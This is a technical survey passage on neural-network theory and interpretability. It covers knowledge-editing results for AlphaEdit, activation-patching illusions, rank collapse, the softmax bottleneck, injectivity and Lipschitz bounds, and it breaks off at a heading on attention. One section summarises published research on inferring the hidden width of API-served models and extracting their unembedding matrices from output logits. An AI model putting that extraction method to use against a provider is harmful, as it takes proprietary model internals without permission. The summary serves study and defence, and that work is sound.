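AlphaEdit outperformed earlier methods in the original tests. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. It also kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits. But the edits affected some knowledge they were meant to leave untouched. The model preferred the correct answer on 67.9% of prompts about related subjects, down from 89.5%.

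*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edited facts for which each model preferred the new answer.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
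| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers with roughly chance accuracy. GPT-J's near-complete recovery is odd, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artifact of the evaluation. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests dropped sharply after about 5,000. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, but Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or the published code was responsible.

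The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 even at 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that it failed on Gemma-2 because the extra normalization after each MLP invalidates the null-space argument. But if an edit leaves the MLP's output for a key unchanged, the normalized output is unchanged too. The normalization is more likely to interfere with writing the new fact than with protecting the old ones.

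The choice of protected keys can greatly affect the result. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with keys from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, reduced Qwen3's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) to nearly zero. With keys collected by the paper's own method, both scores stayed close to their original levels. OLMo2 and Llama3 were stable with either set of keys. The Llama3 result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the projection hardly matters for that model.

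### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers also intervene in subspaces to find out where a model represents something. In activation patching, they run a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes accordingly, they conclude that these activations carry the relevant information. Patching along a single direction v, a vector of length 1, replaces only the component along v:

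patched activation = a + ((a′ − a)·v) v,

where a is the original activation and a′ comes from the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model does not normally use v to pass on the information.

Their example is a linear network whose input x is 1 or −1. Its hidden activations are (x, x, 0) and its output weights are (1, 0, 2), so the output is x. Only the first unit contributes to the output. The second carries x, but its output weight is 0. The third could affect the output but is dormant, since its activation is always 0.

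Patching along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, from an input of −1 into an input of 1, changes the activations from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, as if the patch had replaced x itself. The second unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the third unit passes it to the output. Patching either unit alone has no effect, and neither does patching both in full, because the third unit is 0 for both inputs.

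Both ingredients probably exist in the MLPs of real transformers. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output, and some of these may correlate with the feature of interest. If the matrix also has full rank, then for any given vector, some pattern of hidden activations can write it to the residual stream, even if that pattern never occurs in normal use.

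Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a task called indirect object identification. Given "Lisa and Max went to the park and Max gave a flower to", the model should continue with "Lisa". According to earlier work, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, later heads use this signal to copy the other name, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. They used gradient descent to search that MLP's hidden activations for a direction that would reverse the signal when patched.

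Patching the direction they found lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by about 1.3 logits, while patching all of the MLP's hidden activations raised it by about 0.4. About half of the direction's squared length lay in the null space of the output matrix. That half could not affect the output by itself, but removing it cut the effect of the patch by a factor of about 3.3. Patching the two parts as a two-dimensional subspace removed the effect, as it had in the small network.

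In another test, they repeated the search in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger. A successful patch of this kind is therefore weak evidence about what an MLP has learned.

The same mechanism can affect knowledge editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-1 weight edit. Such an edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain an earlier finding that edits work about as well in layers that don't seem to store the fact as in layers that do.

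Whether "illusion" is the right word is disputed. The hidden activations of the small network can also be written as

(x, x, 0) = x(1, 0, 0) + (x/2)(0, 1, 1) + (x/2)(0, 1, −1).

The last two terms contribute x and −x to the output, so they normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. On this description, v does carry x and does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such cancelling representations. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

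Both sides can accept the algebraic guarantee that patching has no effect if the output matrix maps v to zero. Researchers also hoped that an effect would show where the model represents a feature, but the small network is a counterexample if "represents" means that the model normally uses v. Makelov and colleagues still accept some uses of subspace patching. In the residual stream after layer 8, they found a direction along which patching reversed the model's choice of name in about 80% of cases. The direction closely matched the difference between the average activations for the two name orders, and patching along it acted mainly through the heads already known to copy names.

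## Theorems that hold for every network of an architecture

Some theorems hold for every network of a given architecture, whatever its weights, so applying them doesn't require inspecting a trained model. But they constrain a trained model only if the architecture rules out some behaviour.

### Universal approximation and linear regions

The best-known theorem of this kind is universal approximation. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer matches the function to within that tolerance throughout the region. The proof is short for a single input and ReLU units. Straight lines joining points on the function's graph approximate the function, and more points give a closer fit. A network can reproduce these lines using one ReLU unit for each change of slope.

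The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for some number of units. It does not show whether a network of a given size has enough units, or whether training finds the weights. It is vacuous for a trained model because it rules out no continuous function.

Related theory counts the linear regions of a ReLU network. The network is linear on each region of input space where the same units are active, and the ramp f has three such regions. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For example, a layer of 32 ReLU units can compute a zigzag between 0 and 1 with 32 straight pieces. A second such layer repeats its own zigzag on each piece of the first, which gives 32² pieces, and a third gives 32³, or 32,768. A single layer with all 96 units would give at most 97 pieces.

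In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the regions in networks with three layers of 32 units. Lines through the input space of MNIST crossed roughly 96 regions, one per unit, throughout training. Randomizing some of the labels, so that the network had to memorize them, raised the count only slightly. On two-dimensional inputs, a single layer of 96 units would have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The three-layer networks started near that number, and training them to memorize random labels increased the count by only a small factor. Training failed when there was too much to memorize.

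The likely reason is that a unit adds a boundary between regions wherever its input crosses zero. For a unit to add many boundaries along a line, its input must cross zero many times, as in the zigzag. This requires large or finely coordinated weights, which are unlikely at random initialization and apparently hard for gradient descent to find.

Hanin and Rolnick also prove a bound on the average number of regions per unit volume. For N units and n inputs, with N larger than n, it is

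(T·N)ⁿ / n!,

where T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. However, nothing guarantees that T stays moderate during training, so for trained networks the evidence is experimental. If N is at most n, the bound is 2ᴺ, which is simply the number of ways to switch N units on or off. It is therefore vacuous for the full input space of the MNIST network, with 96 units and 784 inputs. Counting the regions of a particular network is no easy alternative. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even approximating the number is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, under most definitions of a region.

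### Rank collapse

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in a deep network made only of attention layers, the vectors at all positions become nearly identical, so the network can no longer tell the tokens apart. This describes what a network must do, unlike universal approximation and region counts, which concern what it could do, but nobody uses this architecture. The effect is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1 (or 0).

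Attention averages vectors from different positions, which makes them more alike. As they become more alike, the positions also choose more similar attention weights, which speeds up the process. If r measures how far the vectors are from being identical, one layer reduces it to at most cr³. The constant c is 4βH/√d, where H is the number of heads, β limits the size of the weights and d is here the length of the query and key vectors. After L layers,

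r_L ≤ c^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · r^(3ᴸ).

With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. With r = 2, it rises to 8, 512 and 134 million, and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees collapse only when the weights are small and the starting vectors are fairly similar, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse far more widely.

Real transformers have skip connections, which can make the conclusion fail. If every value matrix is zero, for example, each layer adds nothing and the original vectors pass through any number of layers unchanged. Dong and colleagues describe their upper bound for networks with skip connections as "vacuously large". They also ran excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through BERT, Albert and XLNet. Without skip connections, the vectors quickly converged in all three models. In theory, MLPs also slow the collapse because they can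 move similar vectors further apart. They did not slow it in this test, but removing the skip connections had also given them inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The zero-matrix example shows only that a network with skip connections can avoid collapse. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) cites earlier work in which transformers with skip connections but no normalization still collapsed. It also found collapse in deep attention-only models that normalize after adding the skip connection.

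Dong and colleagues argued that normalization plays no role in rank collapse, because it cannot increase a matrix's rank. According to *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024), later work refuted this by showing that LayerNorm slows the collapse. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns exact rank and the second concerns how fast the vectors converge. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) addresses only the first, proving that LayerNorm preserves exact rank under the paper's hypotheses.

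Part of the theorem carries over to networks with skip connections. Such a network's output is a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head in some layers and skips the others, and the collapse argument applies to the long paths. Dong and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained to memorize labels, sort letters and find convex hulls. Using only paths through a single head, the models reached accuracies above 80% on memorization, 60% on sorting and 65% on convex hulls, but they did little better than guessing when they used only long paths.

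### The softmax bottleneck

Skip connections do not bypass the last step of a language model, where the unembedding turns the final vector h into logits. If h has d entries, then

logits = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + h_d u_d,

where each uᵢ is a fixed vector with one entry per token. Every logit vector the model can produce is a combination of these d vectors, so it lies in a subspace of dimension at most d. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 3% of the dimensions. This limit is the softmax bottleneck. It also limits universal approximation: Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, note that the known theorem for models with this kind of output requires a sufficiently large d, whereas a real model's width is fixed.

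The hypothesis holds for most language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still treats this output layer as standard, and adds a second way to compute the prediction that is less limited by the bottleneck.

#### Tokens that a model cannot predict

Suppose a model has width 1 and three tokens, whose unembedding entries are −1, 0 and 1. If the final hidden state is h, the logits are −h, 0 and h. The third token has the largest logit when h is positive, and the first does when h is negative, so the second can at best tie. In general, if a token's unembedding vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. A model that always outputs the token with the largest logit can therefore produce such a token only when there is a tie.

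Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez searched 150 public models for tokens that the model can never rank first (*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, 2022). They found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but these were mostly stray characters and other noise, and only two were word stems. With many dimensions, a token's output vector rarely lies inside the convex hull of the others. For random output layers with 10,000 tokens, the researchers expect no such tokens once the width exceeds about 30.

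Even with a width of 2, a model can rank any token first if the tokens' vectors lie on a circle, because each vector is then a corner of the shape they form. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that with a width of at least 2, a model can match the most likely token and its probability as closely as desired. The bottleneck restricts the rest of the distribution. For example, a model with four tokens and a width of 2 can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. The bottleneck theorem rules out almost no choice of top token in a model thousands of dimensions wide.

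#### Inferring the width of a proprietary model

The same theorem is informative to outsiders. Clean outputs contain at most d independent directions, so an outsider can estimate d by collecting outputs until the number of independent ones stops growing. Log-probabilities are enough for this, because subtracting each output's average removes the constant by which they differ from the logits.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) recovered the exact widths of several Pythia models in this way. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs, whose singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, partly because widths are usually powers of two. They suspected that corrupted outputs had added the remaining directions. In the same month, Carlini, Paleka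 and colleagues (2024) reported widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they also recovered the two models' entire unembedding matrices, up to symmetries that cannot be determined from outputs.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the width. The count can be lower than the true width if the unembedding nearly ignores some directions, as it does in GPT-2 Small.

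Later work has extracted more from the outputs. The final normalization places the internal vectors on a sphere, which the unembedding stretches into an ellipsoid. According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), fitting this ellipsoid determines the unembedding up to a rotation or reflection, whereas the subspace alone determines it only up to an invertible matrix. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the ellipsoid to identify the model behind an output. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) aims to estimate a model's width, depth and parameter count when the provider reveals only the log-probability of each sampled token.

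Every network with this output layer has such a subspace, but the trained weights determine which one. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of a small Pythia model did not fit the subspaces of the checkpoints before and after it. A customer could therefore use the subspace to detect an unannounced change to a model, but not to predict what the new model will do.

### Injectivity

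*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are injective with probability 1, meaning that different prompts up to the maximum length all produce different final vectors at their last position. This holds even though there are far more possible prompts than dimensions in the vector. The theorem covers transformers of the usual kind, in which each position receives information only from earlier ones, with smooth activation functions such as GELU. It assumes that the weights start at random and that training takes any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

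The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Like a polynomial, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random weights therefore have probability 0 of giving both prompts the same vector. A gradient step does not map a region with positive volume to a set with volume zero, so the result still holds after training. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so it holds for all of them at once.

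The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share exactly the same final vector, although nobody may ever find such a pair.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in several open models by comparing the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two vectors closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also took ten prompts with especially close vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. For Gemma3-1B, this meant comparing about 343 billion pairs.

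These measured distances are more informative than the theorem, which gives no minimum distance. A model that multiplies everything it reads from the first half of a prompt by 10⁻³⁰ can still be injective, even though that half has no practical effect on its output. The theorem also holds for untrained networks. It implies that the final vector determines every fact about the prompt, whether or not the model uses that fact. Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, which trains a classifier to read a fact from a model's activations. Injectivity does rule out missing information as the reason a probe failed. But since the information is always there, its presence is no evidence that the model uses it.

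Their method for recovering prompts also depends on distances. It needs the vector at every position, and it reconstructs the text one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. If the vectors contain noise, success is guaranteed only when the error is less than half the smallest gap between candidates, and the injectivity theorem does not establish how large that gap is. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the law should treat stored activations like the user's text, which their experiments support better than the theorem does.

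### How much one token can matter

Attention also limits how much influence a single token can have. Suppose that a head's attention scores all lie between −A and A. The softmax then gives each of n tokens a weight of at most

eᴬ / (n·e⁻ᴬ) = e²ᴬ / n.

For A = 2, this is at most 5.5% with 1,000 tokens and 0.055% with 100,000. Changing one token therefore changes the head's output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. If the later layers cannot amplify small differences without limit, the same holds for the whole network. Hahn proved such a bound in 2020 for transformers with fixed weights and no layer normalization.

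PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the correct answer. But by Hahn's bound, flipping a bit before the last position hardly changes the output when the string is long, so no fixed transformer of this kind can keep its outputs for even and odd strings clearly apart at every length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts another of Hahn's results, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute PARITY at all if each head attends to exactly one position, a restriction that ordinary softmax attention does not have.

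Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why the 2020 bound does not describe real models well. Layer normalization can magnify a difference of order 1/n back to full size when it divides by a tiny standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak (2022) used this to construct a transformer that computes PARITY, but they could not get a transformer to learn such a solution through training. The bound also suggests that transformers should struggle to report the first bit of a long string, which they learn easily. The bound's constant grows exponentially with the size of the query and key weights, so the bound may not rule anything out at ordinary lengths.

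Hahn and Rofin therefore ask which functions a transformer can represent robustly. They use average sensitivity, the expected number of single-bit flips that change the answer for a random string. For strings of length n, this average is n for PARITY, about √n for MAJORITY (whether there are more ones than zeros) and 1 for reporting the first bit.

Their theorem adds a small random change of size ρ to the weights and considers the mean squared change in the output, S(ρ, n). For a transformer that answers 1 or −1 and whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers,

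lim (ρ→0) lim inf (n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n→∞) (average sensitivity / n) − ε,

where ε shrinks exponentially with the width. For PARITY the right-hand side is close to 1, the same error as always answering 0. However small the change to the weights, it ruins the answers on long enough strings. For MAJORITY and the first bit, average sensitivity grows more slowly than n, so the theorem guarantees no such fragility.

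The fragility comes from normalization, which can magnify differences of order 1/n only when the standard deviation it divides by is close to zero. A small random change to the weights usually increases that standard deviation. The weights that compute PARITY therefore lie in a sharp minimum, a very narrow valley of the loss that gradient descent has difficulty finding.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness increased steadily with length for PARITY. It was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased for three other functions: MAJORITY, the first bit, and the average of all bits. In transformers learning PARITY on 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero. They also trained transformers on part of the input–output table of random functions of ten bits. On the remaining inputs, the models' answers were less sensitive than the true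 ones.

Unlike universal approximation or injectivity, this theorem predicts a specific failure. A transformer that learns PARITY on short strings should fail on longer ones unless its weights are exactly right, and earlier experiments had repeatedly found this failure. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, learn PARITY easily and handle longer strings, so not all neural networks have this limit. However, the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin prove it for encoders, in which every position has access to the whole input, not for the decoders used in most language models. It also describes the loss around a solution and doesn't cover the course of training.

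Step-by-step reasoning removes the difficulty by letting a model write down the running parity after each bit. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 stands for an odd count. Each entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string, so its sensitivity stays constant regardless of the string's length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to do this, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

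*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that, if an unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, there are many problems that transformers cannot solve without intermediate steps, whatever their weights. One is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. PARITY differs because suitable weights exist but are hard to find. Both limits apply to answers given in a single pass, and a model that can write as many intermediate steps as the problem needs may escape them.

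## Lipschitz bounds on ordinarily trained networks

Architecture theorems hold whatever the weights are. A Lipschitz bound depends on the weights of one particular network, and it limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. The global Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The local Lipschitz constant over a region is the smallest L that works for all pairs in that region, so it can't exceed the global one. The ramp from the opening section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has a global constant of 1, because its steepest slope is 1. Between 2 and 3 it is flat, so its local constant there is 0. The bars ‖·‖ stand for ordinary Euclidean length unless another measure is mentioned.

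### Certifying a prediction

Suppose a classifier's highest score leads the second highest by m. If the input moves a distance r, the vector of scores moves at most Lr. As with the logits of a language model earlier, the lead then shrinks by at most √2 times that distance. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

r < m / (√2·L).

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove this for local constants too, provided the region contains every input within r. With a lead of 2 and L = 10, no input change shorter than 0.14 can alter the prediction. The certificate remains correct if an upper bound replaces L in the formula, but a bound that is a thousand times too large shrinks the radius by the same factor.

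### The product bound

The simplest upper bound comes from treating the layers one at a time. If g has Lipschitz constant L₁ and h has L₂, then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(y))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, and adding a bias doesn't change distances. For a network of matrices and ReLUs, the product of the matrices' largest singular values is therefore an upper bound on L.

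In the ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the first layer is the column (1, 1) and the output layer is the row (1, −1). Each has a single nonzero singular value, √2, so the product bound is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the slope is 1 between 0 and 1, where only the first ReLU is active, and the two ReLUs' slopes cancel above 1. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), the layers have the same singular values, but the slopes add up to 2 above 1. The product bound depends only on the singular values, so it is the same for both networks and must be at least 2 to hold for the second.

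### Four ways to be loose

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, construct small networks that show where the product bound goes wrong. The first has two units in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is a million, but the true constant is 0. Because y is never negative, the input to the second ReLU is never positive, so z is always 0. The second neuron is dead, meaning it is inactive for every input that can reach it.

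Ruling out such cases requires working out which activations can occur, and computing tight ranges for them is intractable in general. Kuang and colleagues attribute the looseness to dead neurons, biases and ill-conditioned weight matrices (those whose singular values differ greatly), and propose to counter all three through the network's design and training.

Biases determine which units are active together. Kuang and colleagues consider d ReLU units that all receive the same input x and have output weights alternating between −1 and 1. The product bound is d. If the biases are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the units switch on one after another, and every second unit cancels the slope of the one before it, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the units with weight −1 are active between x = −1 and x = 1, and the constant is d/2. With 100 units, the same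 weights give a constant of 1 or 50, depending on the biases. If the units are sines instead of ReLUs, some biases make them cancel so that the network's output is the same for every x.

The product bound also depends on how one writes the network down. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged. With λ = 10 for its first unit, the ramp becomes

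f(x) = 10·ReLU(x/10) − ReLU(x − 1),

and the product bound rises from 2 to 10.1. A larger λ makes it as large as one likes. Every ReLU network has such inflated twins. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, find the same defect in bounds on how much the output changes when the weights change. Their remedy is to work with products of weights along paths through the network, in which λ and 1/λ cancel. It covers skip connections and pooling but not attention.

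The product bound can be loose even in a network with no nonlinearity. If one layer stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second by the same factor, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together return the input unchanged. The true constant is then 1, but the product bound is 100. The bound is exact only if the direction that the first layer stretches most is mapped to the direction that the second layer stretches most, and here those directions are perpendicular. Kuang and colleagues prove that when a stack of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product bound is exact only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

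### How loose the bound is in practice

Small amounts of looseness in each layer's bound multiply with depth. In randomly initialized networks with sine and cosine units, Kuang and colleagues put the looseness at a factor of √2 per layer, which would come to about 1,000 after 20 layers. They cite earlier experiments in which the product bound was too large by factors ranging from 10² to more than 10²⁰. However, researchers usually judge a bound by comparing it with other upper bounds, because nobody knows the true Lipschitz constant.

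Kuang and colleagues instead searched for pairs of inputs between which the output changes as steeply as possible. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on L. For small, ordinarily trained MNIST classifiers, the product bound averaged 187 and the steepest slope found averaged 59, so the product bound was too large by a factor of at most about 3.2. For a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, the factor was at most 1.7. The product bound can therefore be fairly close to L in shallow networks.

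Even the exact constant would give weak certificates for these MNIST classifiers. If the top score leads by 10, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.04, and a constant of 59 would certify 0.12. Yet when Kuang and colleagues used gradients to search for changes of length up to 0.5 that cause misclassification, the error rate rose only from 1.7% to 13%. This suggests that most images tolerate much larger changes than a global constant can certify, although a failed search doesn't prove that an image is safe. The global constant describes the steepest place in input space, which may be far from a given image.

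### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Finding the exact global constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove this for a particularly simple kind of network,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

which has no biases and in which no slopes can cancel through negative output weights. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the vectors a₁, …, aₙ. There are 2ⁿ subsets to choose from. Known algorithms avoid checking them all when the input has few dimensions, but the power of n in their running time grows with the dimension. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid such growth.

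Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 (about 5% error) for deep ReLU networks with a single input, unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case and don't show that the problem is hard for typical trained networks, but they explain why practical methods compute only upper bounds.

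### LipSDP

The best-known tighter bound is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It keeps track of how the units' changes combine, where the product bound keeps only one number per layer. The method compares two inputs that differ by Δx:

1. For each hidden unit, let u be the difference between its two inputs and v the difference between its two outputs.
2. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and u, and v(u − v) is never negative.
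3. Multiply each of these quantities by a number t ≥ 0, with a separate t for each unit, and add them all to the squared change in the network's output. The sum is at least as large as the squared change itself.
4. If the sum is at most ρ·‖Δx‖² for all possible values of Δx and the v's, then L is at most √ρ. Search for the t's that allow the smallest ρ.

The condition in the last step holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Minimizing ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that has reliable solvers. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general form for activation functions whose slope lies between any two numbers α and β.

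For the ramp, both units receive the same change Δx, and the output changes by v₁ − v₂. Setting both t's to 2 gives

(v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₁(Δx − v₁) + 2v₂(Δx − v₂) = Δx² − (Δx − v₁ − v₂)² ≤ Δx².

So ρ = 1, and LipSDP gives the true constant, whereas the product bound gave 2. LipSDP is exact here because it accounts for the output weights having opposite signs.

The result holds for every choice of biases, because a unit's inputs are wx + b and wy + b, and their difference is w(x − y) for any b. This helps with the ramp, but in general it can make the bound loose. For the 100 alternating units above, any bound that ignores biases must be at least 50, even when the actual biases make the Lipschitz constant 1. Kuang and colleagues point out that this looseness can be proportional to a layer's width and can occur at every layer.

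Rescaling matters less when each unit has its own t, because the t's can compensate for any rescaling. A variant with one t per layer takes less computation but cannot compensate in this way, and Kuang and colleagues note that rescaling can inflate its bound as well.

The semidefinite program also needs more computing resources as networks grow. Avant and Morgansen could run LipSDP on a seven-layer MNIST network, but it ran out of memory on their larger networks, which included AlexNet and VGG-16, two image classifiers from the 2010s.

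### Local bounds

A local bound can use the biases, because within a small region many ReLUs never switch. For a network with three weight matrices, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs is

J(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Over a ball, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which any J(x) in the ball stretches a vector. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, bound it as follows. They first use bound propagation, a method that carries ranges of possible activations through the network, to find a range for each unit's input. If the range is entirely positive, the unit's entry in D is 1, and if it is entirely negative, the entry is 0. Otherwise the entry could be anything from 0 to 1. They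 then work backwards from the output, multiplying by one matrix at a time and keeping upper and lower limits for every entry of the product. If time allows, they split an uncertain unit into an active and an inactive case and bound each case separately.

For the ramp on the region from 2 to 3, both units are certainly active, so J = 1 − 1 = 0 and the bound is exact. On the region from −1 to 2, both units are uncertain, so the method can only restrict J to between −1 and 1, and the bound is 1, the same as the global constant.

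Enlarging the region generally makes more units uncertain. Because each uncertain unit could be active or inactive, the calculation has to allow for combinations that no input produces. The ranges of later units then widen, which makes still more units uncertain. Avant and Morgansen observed this effect with a simpler method, which fixes one input and multiplies layer by layer, but reduces the weight of units that are inactive at that input. For example, if a unit's input is −1 at the fixed point and can rise to at most 1 in the region, the unit is weighted by 1/2; if its input can rise to 9, the weight is 0.9. On AlexNet and VGG-16, the resulting bounds were far below the product bound for small regions and approached it as the regions grew.

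Shi and colleagues measure changes by their largest entry, the max norm. For images, this is the largest change to any one pixel value. The table shows their averages over 100 test images.

| Network | Product bound | Local bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 3,257 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 1.05 million |
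| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 25,096 |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are sets of small colour photographs. The local bounds are between 8 and about 3,500 times smaller than the product bounds. On a tiny network where the true local constant could be computed, it was 12.13, compared with 12.28 for the local bound without case-splitting and 24.31 for the product bound. The exact method didn't finish within 1,000 seconds once the hidden layers had twice as many units.

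Whether these bounds are informative depends on the certificates they give. In the max norm, each score can change by at most L times the largest pixel change, so pixel changes smaller than m/(2L) cannot overturn a lead of m. Suppose the lead is 10 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary images store 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. For the three-layer MNIST network, the product bound certifies a change of 0.0015, which is less than one level and so covers no altered image. The local bound certifies 0.013, or about three levels. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the local bound certifies about 0.000005, or 1/800 of a level, so it is vacuous for stored images even though it is 348 times tighter than the product bound.

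Avant and Morgansen's certificates leave a similar gap in Euclidean distance. For one image and an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, the local bound certified that no change shorter than 0.0042 could alter the prediction. That radius is about ten times the one from the global bound, but the smallest change they found that altered the prediction had a length of 2.6. The true minimum lies between 0.0042 and 2.6, which differ by a factor of about 600.

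### Attention

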